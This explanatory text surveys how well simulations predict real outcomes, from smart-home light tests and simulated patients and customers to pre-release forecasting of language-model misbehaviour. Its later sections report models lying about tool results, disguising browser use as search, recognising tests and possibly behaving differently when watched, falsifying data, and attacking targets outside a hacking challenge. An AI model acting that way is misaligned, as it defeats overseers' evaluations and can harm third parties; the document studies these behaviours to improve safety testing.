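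A second agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last. It took the intended actions in 23 of 32 trials (72%), took different actions in six and did nothing in three. Zhan and colleagues had required at least 80% in advance, so they reported no false clearance rate for this agent. Excluding runs in which the agent didn't take the intended actions helps to isolate errors in the simulator, but a certificate for the whole system would have to include them, because someone who asks for the lights to go off would count an agent that does nothing as a failure.

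### Predicting false clearances

Measuring every device after every kind of command would be slow, so the team tested whether failures in some tasks could predict failures in another. They sorted the calibration trials into classes by the property checked, the type of command and the chain of devices involved. If k of n simulated passes in a class failed in reality, the predicted risk was

(k + ½)/(n + 1).

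The added terms keep the forecast from being exactly 0 or 1. For example, no failures in 30 trials gives a risk of 1.6%. When a class had no data, the method used a broader class.

The researchers settled on these forecasts before testing them on a door sensor that triggered a lamp, a combination they had never measured with physical devices. The passes they checked came from the software-only level, so this part of the study did not test SimuHome's own verdicts. The camera recorded failures in 7 of 36 trials across three sessions in natural light, and in 31 of 96 trials across eight later sessions in which curtains controlled the light.

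The team compared forecasts using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Three sessions, natural light | Eight sessions, controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (always 1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Rates by device chain and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
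| SimVerity | 0.111 | 0.088 |

A forecaster who knew each group's overall failure rate in advance, and predicted it for every trial, would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. SimVerity did better in both groups, so it had some success identifying which trials would fail. In all eleven sessions, it also beat the forecast based only on device chain and delay.

The eleven wins are weaker evidence than eleven independent wins would be, because the eight later sessions took place on one day and six of them had the same results as one another in all 12 trials. If the sessions were independent and the two forecasts equally good, the probability of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. But the eight sessions contained at most three different patterns of results, and the probability of three wins out of three by chance is 1 in 8.

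The simple record of each device's past delays beat SimVerity in seven of the eight controlled sessions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such records work best when conditions stay the same, while SimVerity's broader classes may cope better with change. The three sessions in natural light are too few to test this. A developer who can measure the actual devices in stable conditions should probably use those measurements.

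### Two simulators that never disagreed

Running a second simulator takes much less work than setting up cameras. Zhan and colleagues tried this with S5-HES, which Siriweera, Rangila and colleagues designed to generate smart-home data for research (*S5-HES Agent*, 2026). Zhan and colleagues compared S5-HES and SimuHome with the stored results of 160 physical trials. S5-HES gave no result for 40 trials because it could not represent a delay of 0.05 seconds. Both simulators passed the other 120, but the camera had recorded failures in 21 of them.

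When both simulators had to pass a trial, the false clearance rate for the state reported by the software fell from 20 in 160 to 0 in 120. Neither simulator had detected any failures; the rate fell because all 20 had occurred at the 0.05-second delay, where S5-HES abstained.

Two simulators' agreement that a scenario is safe is weaker evidence if they would also be likely to agree when it is unsafe. Suppose 10% of scenarios fail in reality, and a simulator passes 95% of the safe scenarios and 20% of the unsafe ones. After a scenario passes once, its chance of failing in reality falls from 10% to 2.3%. If a second simulator has the same accuracy but makes its errors independently, a second pass lowers the chance to 0.5%. If it always makes the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 2.3%. If both simulators pass every scenario, safe or not, the chance remains 10%.

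When delays are brief, the two smart-home simulators resemble this last case. The evidence for S5-HES's realism would not have revealed the problem either. Siriweera and colleagues compared its device messages with recorded ones and found them 88% to 90% similar in their fields, data types, ranges and meaning. But a message can match in all four respects and still list a lamp as off when it is on.

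Programs developed separately can still share errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification without discussing their work. In a million tests, the programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and in some tests eight failed together.

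Simulators don't have to be fully independent for their agreement to be useful. The philosopher Corey Dethier makes this point about climate models in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*. Many of his colleagues regard agreement between these models as weak evidence because the models share assumptions. Dethier argues that agreement can still support a claim over its negation if each model is more likely to give the agreed result when the claim is true than when it is false, and the models' errors don't overlap too much. A simulator that passes a light whether or not it has gone dark does not meet the first condition.

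Driving simulators provide a more favourable example because they often disagree with each other. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) combined two simulators and reported a failure only when both agreed. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the "real" results came from a third simulator, a detailed replica of a small physical car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) used agreement between simulators to guide the search for dangerous roads. On average, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in other simulators, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator. The study did not check the failures with a physical car.

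Both methods are better suited to finding bugs than to certifying safety. Ignoring a failure that only one simulator shows saves engineers from chasing false alarms, but it can also lead them to dismiss a correct warning and clear an unsafe system. For a certificate, investigating any scenario that fails in either simulator would be more cautious. Even that would not have helped with the lights, because neither simulator showed a failure.

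### From lights to heaters

Zhan and colleagues chose lights because a failure is harmless. They are concerned about devices such as a space heater on a smart plug, which an agent might report as off when it is still running. A lamp that turns off a fraction of a second late shows how a simulated pass can be wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often a heater would stay on.

The settled state is more relevant to the danger from a heater, and the lights never failed in that state in 240 trials. But even if the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a failure rate of 1.2%, which would mean four or five failures a year for a heater switched off once a day. The audit's rules may also partly explain the lack of failures, since a session counted only if its settled control checks agreed. If a light had stayed on, that rule could have excluded the failure by discarding the session.

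Brief delays could be dangerous when one action must finish before another begins. The camera was too slow to establish the order of such events, so no verdict was reached in the audit on any of the 20 comparisons that depended on that order.

The rates also vary greatly between buildings. The team repeated parts of the audit in an office and a second home, with different devices. In the first home, every light failed the check at the moment its command reported completion, but none did in 200 trials at the other two sites, where the software waited for the device to confirm a change before reporting completion. The cameras at those sites could not time events within a second, so they provide no evidence about brief failures like the 42 in the first home. More trials with the same two lights would narrow the confidence interval around 17.5%, but a developer would need many more homes to estimate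 how often such failures occur in general.

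## Simulated people in place of real users

Developers of chatbots and customer-service agents often simulate users by having a second language model play a patient or a customer. This lets them run thousands of conversations cheaply.

### Patients played by a language model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each case might indicate. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to act as the patient. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally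 use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models. They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to consult one of the three models. They ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and case.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
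|---|---|---|
| Model, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

These are success rates, so the sim-to-real gap in failures is the simulated rate minus the human rate. With simulated patients, the gap is at least 26 percentage points for naming a relevant condition and at least 13 for choosing the right level of care. People using a model chose the right level of care no more often than the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition. They also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

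### Where information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with more than 90% of the time when they had the full case. This was partly because people left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but didn't say that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o suggested lying down in a dark room. Another participant with the same case mentioned the sudden onset, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care.

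Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition to about two-thirds of participants, but only about a third of all participants named one in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than the models at identifying relevant conditions.

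Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training. That knowledge may help a simulated patient mention the right symptoms and recognise a good suggestion.

Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Repeating a conversation therefore adds almost no information. The paper gives the simulated average a margin of error of 5.6 points, which assumes the 300 conversations are independent. The uncertainty about other medical cases is much larger, because the conversations cover only ten cases.

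The simulated patients also did not show which cases people would find hard. For the level of care, the trend lines predict that human accuracy differs by only 20 to 33 points, depending on the model, between a case that every simulated patient got right and one that they all got wrong. For conditions, simulated accuracy had no relationship to human accuracy. Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores would correct the average but leave the scores for most individual cases wrong.

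The human participants also differed from real patients, because they were acting out written cases for £2.25 each. A real patient has more reason to persist and can answer questions that the written case doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or miss a symptom that the case spells out. The gap between simulated patients and real ones could therefore be larger or smaller than the trial suggests. The researchers collected their data in 2024 and expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether real users would benefit.

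### Customers who are easy to serve

Two studies from 2026 made a similar comparison for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Both used τ-bench, a popular test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop while a language model plays the customer. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, about 14 points more than with people.

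The researchers describe the simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent, and their transcripts suggest several reasons:

- **Fuller information.** In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. A person and GPT-4o both gave the same name and postcode. The person typed them as a bare fragment, failed the identity check and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o three.
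- **More cooperation.** When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person repeated bluntly that it was wrong. GPT-4o apologised for its own uncertainty and offered the agent something else to do. About 49% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's.
- **Less variation.** People mixed long messages with very short ones, and 29% of their messages had three words or fewer. For GPT-4o the figure was 1%.

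The study doesn't establish how much each habit contributes to the gap, because the simulators differed from people in many ways at once. Correcting the habits is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the average difference between simulated and human success rates across difficulty levels grew from 18 percentage points to 29.

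Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, so the lower rates are not evidence that the models behave like real people.

The human success rate may itself be too high. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and discarded those in which the participant had not played the part well enough. Real customers can be careless too, and their conversations would still count in actual use.

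Participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's scores. Of the conversations it marked as failures, they considered 71% successful, and of those it marked as passes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The score measures the state of the database rather than whether customers got what they wanted, so even a perfectly realistic simulated customer would not fix this.

### A small average gap that hides large errors

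In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. They ran each shopping task five times, then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. When participants in the United States took the place of the simulated customer, the average was 45.2%, only 4.8 points lower.

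However, simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across the six difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. These errors partly cancel in the overall average, like the false alarms and false clearances in the earlier 100-scenario example.

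Some of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row. Another round of simulated runs on those tasks would probably have produced some successes too.

The gap also depended on the customer. White participants who spoke Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6%, almost exactly the simulated figure, although their results still differed from the simulated ones by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels. Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English had a success rate of 39.4%, and those aged 55 and over had a rate of 33.4%.

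The causes of failure also differed between real and simulated users. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged the user responsible for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer relying on simulation would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and do less to help it handle confused or incomplete requests.

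### Measuring how the error varies

Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, argue that a single average error can hide rare but serious failures. They propose a curve that shows how the error is distributed across scenarios, where a scenario might be a survey question or a type of customer request. For yes-or-no outcomes, the procedure is:

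1. For each scenario, compute the average outcome with real people and the average in simulation.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the true human average. With n people and confidence γ, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that extends √(ln(2/(1 − γ))/2n) on either side of the observed average.
3. Find the point in that interval that is farthest from the simulated average. Record the distance as the scenario's discrepancy.
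4. Sort the discrepancies from smallest to largest. The curve's height at τ is the value that a share τ of them do not exceed.
5. To bound the true discrepancy for a share τ of scenarios, read the curve slightly further along, at γτ + (1 − γ).

Step 3 accounts for small samples. Suppose an agent fails with 25% of simulated users and 30% of real ones, and γ is 90%. With 50 real users, the interval extends 17 points on either side of 30%, so the recorded discrepancy is 22 points. The discrepancy falls to about 10 points with 500 real users and about 7 with 5,000. A scenario with little human data therefore counts as a poor match until more data show otherwise.

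Step 5 is necessary because up to a tenth of the intervals may miss the true average, which can make a bad scenario look better than it is. The tester can rely on only nine-tenths of the worst 10% of scenarios, or 9% of all scenarios, to show a discrepancy at least as large as the true one. The tester therefore reads the curve at 91% to bound the true discrepancy for 90% of scenarios.

The true discrepancy for a new scenario drawn from the same population is within the bound with probability at least τ minus a correction that shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

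### Two simulators with the same average error

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100 equally common types of request, and two simulators understate how often it fails. Simulator A's estimate of the failure rate is 5 percentage points too low for every type. Simulator B's estimate is 1 point too low for 90 types and 41 points too low for the other 10, perhaps because those 10 involve upset or confused customers.

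| Understatement of the failure rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 5 points | 5 points |
| Typical (median) type | 5 points | 1 point |
| Average over the worst tenth | 5 points | 41 points |
| Overall average if the ten difficult types grow to 30% of requests | 5 points | 13 points |

With plenty of data, A's curve is a flat line at 5, while B's stays at 1 for the first 90% of types and then jumps to 41. The average over the worst tenth, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*, summarizes the end of the curve in one number. A developer who cares how the agent treats most customers would prefer B, but one worried about upset customers would prefer A.

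### Simulated survey respondents

Iyengar and colleagues applied the method to 235 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. They asked four language models to answer each question 200 times, each time as a person of a given country, age, education and other characteristics. They converted all answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and measured the discrepancy on each question as the squared difference between the average simulated answer and the average answer of up to 500 real respondents.

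GPT-4o had the most stable curve, followed closely by GPT-5 mini. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger errors on their worst questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were about equally accurate on a typical question, but GPT-4o's largest advantages were much bigger than Llama's. All four models beat random answers on more than 80% of questions. A simple method that predicted each answer from real answers to similar questions, without simulated people, also did well over most of the curve.

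The formal guarantee is much weaker than the curves suggest. With 235 questions, the strict version of the method gives no useful bound beyond about the 89th percentile, so it can't certify anything about the worst tenth. Iyengar and colleagues also used 200 of the questions to predict the average human answers to the other 35. At a target of 50% coverage, GPT-4o's intervals contained 32 of the 35 answers but spanned half the scale on average. At a target of 80%, the intervals spanned the whole scale. The guarantee also assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger population, which the researchers acknowledge is not strictly true of a curated survey.

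The studies of patients and customers have too little data for such a curve. Zhou and colleagues had only three people attempt each of their 165 tasks, and a 90% interval from three yes-or-no outcomes extends 71 percentage points on either side. Bean and colleagues had about 60 responses for each combination of model and case, but only ten cases, so the worst tenth is a single case.

### When the average is enough

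Certifying an overall failure rate doesn't require the whole curve. Suppose simulators A and B both show a failure rate of 4% on the usual mix of requests, while the real rate is 9%. Both need the same correction of five percentage points, whether the missing failures are spread evenly or concentrated in ten types of request. The curve can't supply this correction because it shows the size of each discrepancy but not its direction.

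The average also takes far less data to measure. The 495 human conversations in the study by Zhou and colleagues are too few for a useful curve, but if they are treated as independent, they are enough to estimate the human success rate to within about four points and so to detect a gap of 14 points.

This defence of averages holds only while the mix of scenarios, including the mix of users, stays the same. At the success rates Seshadri and colleagues found for each group, a shop whose American customers were 90% speakers of Standard American English and 10% speakers of African American Vernacular English would have a success rate of about 49.5%, so the simulated 50% would be almost right. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be about 40.5%, and the simulator would understate failures by more than nine percentage points. A quantile curve across tasks would not show this error either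 if each task's average pooled all the customers. To detect it, the tester would have to treat each combination of task and group as a separate scenario and recruit enough people for each.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Developers who already have users can also build tests from real conversations, so that at least the opening requests come from people.

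## Forecasting a language model's misbehaviour before release

OpenAI builds tests from real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with the actual rates after release. They work at OpenAI and studied the company's own models.

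### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
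5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's replies to real users, and compare the two rates.

A scenario x is a conversation up to the user's latest message. The outcome function is the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which follows written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and scores a reply 1 if it finds that kind and 0 otherwise. The user's messages and the new model are real, but the model answers in a test environment, where web search and other tools may not work as they do in ChatGPT. Grading its reply there gives f_sim(x), and grading its reply to the same conversation in ChatGPT would give f_real(x). The mix of scenarios also differs from the mix after release, because the conversations took place with the previous model.

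The method covers one reply at a time. The user can't react to the new model's answer, so misbehaviour that develops over several turns may not appear. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The same grader scores both sets of replies, so comparing them may not reveal its errors. If the grader wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 replies, the forecast and the measured rate are both about 10 too high and can still agree. An error that size hardly matters for a common misbehaviour, but GPT-5.4's measured rate of extremist content was only 4.6 per 100,000. A close match therefore shows that OpenAI can predict how often its grader will flag replies, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. To detect deception, the grader also uses the model's written reasoning, so it can miss deception that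 doesn't appear there.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

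The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history. If people make their riskiest requests in Temporary Chats, the rates across all conversations could be higher than the study's.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the test environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but the team did not produce them entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

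The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rates as its forecast for the new model. The other, called Challenging Prompts, tests the new model on real requests that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI had such tests for nine of the harmful-content categories.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

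The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, it is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changed. The typical error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

The preregistered comparison scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of flagged replies. The simulation's forecast scored better than one based on the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on one category, *fabricated facts*, in which a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Without that category, the simulation would have scored better overall. The team had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for this category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simpler method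 look worse. They found and corrected the error after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Its forecast was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

The simulation also did well at predicting the direction of large changes. Among the harmful-content categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, 13 changes across the three releases were at least that large. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts baseline predicted seven (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts and the baseline therefore predicted no change. Developers can't know before release which changes will be large, so accuracy across changes of all sizes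 matters too. Over all 27 comparable changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the baseline 16.

These predictions compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both equally cancel. For harassment, the simulated rate barely changed, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4. Someone who compared the new simulated rate with the old real one would have expected harassment to fall by about a third.

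### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The sim-to-real gap is

(35.2 − 1.7)/100,000 = 0.000335,

or about a thirtieth of a percentage point. But the real rate is also 35.2/1.7 ≈ 21 times the forecast. In 100 million replies, OpenAI would have expected 1,700 cases and found 35,200.

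| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Real rate | Real rate minus forecast | Real rate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +33.5 | 20.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +195.1 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | +3.3 | 3.5 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | −92.2 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | +8.6 | 1.0 |

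*Rates are per 100,000 replies.*

The forecast for fabricated facts had almost six times the absolute error of the forecast for calculator hacking, but a much smaller relative error. Absolute error is the better guide to how many extra people a misbehaviour affects. For a certificate, however, an error matters in proportion to the threshold, and thresholds for rare harms are low. If OpenAI had required calculator hacking to stay below 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have easily met that threshold and the certificate would have been false. With a threshold of 400 per 100,000 for fabricated facts, the forecast would have led to the right decision despite its larger absolute error.

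A fixed absolute tolerance, such as the 0.02 in the worked example of Risk Estimation Fidelity, can be meaningless for rare harms. A forecast of zero for all 20 categories would have met it, because even the most common misbehaviour occurred in only 0.3% of replies. By contrast, only seven of the 20 forecasts are within the limits used for drug bioequivalence (0.80 to 1.25 times the real rate), even before allowing for sampling error.

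Chance alone can make relative error large when there are few cases. Suppose the true rate of a misbehaviour is one in 100,000 replies. A test of 200,000 replies would produce two cases on average, but about one test in seven would produce none. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the forecast from such a test would be 0.25 per 100,000, a quarter of the true rate, even with a perfect simulation. Their usual measure also divides the larger rate by the smaller one, so it doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low.

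A safety margin wide enough to cover the error for calculator hacking, a factor of 20.7, would make most of the forecasts useless. For example, multiplying the harassment forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 by that factor gives an upper limit of about 756, roughly 12 times the real rate.

### An unrealistic environment or outdated conversations

To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations once they were available. Let r(A→B) be the rate of misbehaviour when model A answers conversations recorded with model B in the test environment, and r(A) the real rate for model A. Then

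r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first bracket changes only the conversations, so it measures the error from using outdated ones, while the second changes only the environment. The two brackets are the mix and outcome parts of the gap, expressed as ratios instead of differences.

The two errors can cancel. If outdated conversations doubled the forecast and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right. Engineers who then repaired the environment would make the next forecast twice too high. (He and colleagues' three-error theorem adds absolute values, so it doesn't rely on such luck.)

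For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so outdated conversations explain at most that much of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The environment accounts for the rest, a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because a developer can fix a test environment before release but can't collect conversations with a model that nobody has used yet.

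The team had sampled conversations over a long period and later concluded that the latest weeks might have been a better choice. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions and other settings during those weeks, so the variation did not come only from users.

### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is harder to reproduce when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services will have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

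Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of some network services. For example, if the new agent ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including any error message.

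To test realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The team had repeatedly revised the simulator to mislead this kind of judge, so another judge might identify the real continuation more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version was picked only about 42% of the time.

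A convincing simulation can still change how an agent behaves, just as a realistic street image can change what a driving network does. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself tests for this more directly. The model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original tasks, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars".

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team also tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could replace them. It contains conversations that users agreed to publish, held in 2023 and 2024 with two much older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models.

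Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, only a little better than chance. An outside auditor would usually also lack access to the model's written reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader increased the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

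An auditor could therefore use public conversations to look for large problems before release. The auditor would still need real rates to check the forecasts afterwards, and only the developer can measure those. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test and may act differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low if it never suspects a test in real use. If it suspects a test 5% of the time both in simulation and in real use, both failure rates are 0.95% and the forecast is correct. A forecast can therefore be accurate despite some evaluation awareness, as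 long as the awareness arises equally often and in the same situations in both settings.

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model label conversations as real or as tests, and they searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test and for discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests written to examine alignment |
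|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 62% to 76% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues in the tests, such as exam-style questions, and replayed conversations rarely contain such clues. But the last two measures detect only what a model writes down, so they would miss any suspicion it doesn't state.

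Awareness of being tested has since become more common in specially written tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

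Awareness of being in a simulation can also make test results too pessimistic. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that seemed to have accidental internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source software projects. It often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly pointing out inaccuracies. If the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test overstates the danger in real use, but the institute doesn't yet know whether this is the case.

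Replaying real tasks may not stop agents from suspecting a test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 employee coding tasks with Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of them, against 0.76% in the original tasks. Various other models had produced the originals, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. According to a reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpectedly edited files are typical triggers for this suspicion, in real use as well as in simulation.

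If suspicion of being tested arose at random, the simulated failure rate would fall by only about a tenth, even if the model always behaved well when suspicious. But Astra mentioned a test in its reasoning in about 5,200 tasks, while the grader flagged only 34 tasks for serious misbehaviour. If 1% of those 5,200 tasks would have involved serious misbehaviour without the suspicion, the true number would be more than double the 34 flagged. OpenAI defends the method by reporting that thoughts about grading and monitoring were almost equally common in real and replayed tasks.

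### Harms too rare for the sample

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's 700,000 real conversations. If the search always finds a kind that appears at least ten times, and at most ten new kinds exist, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The evidence that the search is this reliable comes from one retrospective test on a simulation of GPT-5.1, which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was unusually common in that model, so a rarer kind could be harder to find.

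Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean results a tester needs before they count as evidence. Suppose a model's true harm rate is either p or half of p. To make the lower rate ten times more likely relative to the higher one than it was before the test, the tester needs about

n ≈ ln(10)/(p/2) = 4.6/p

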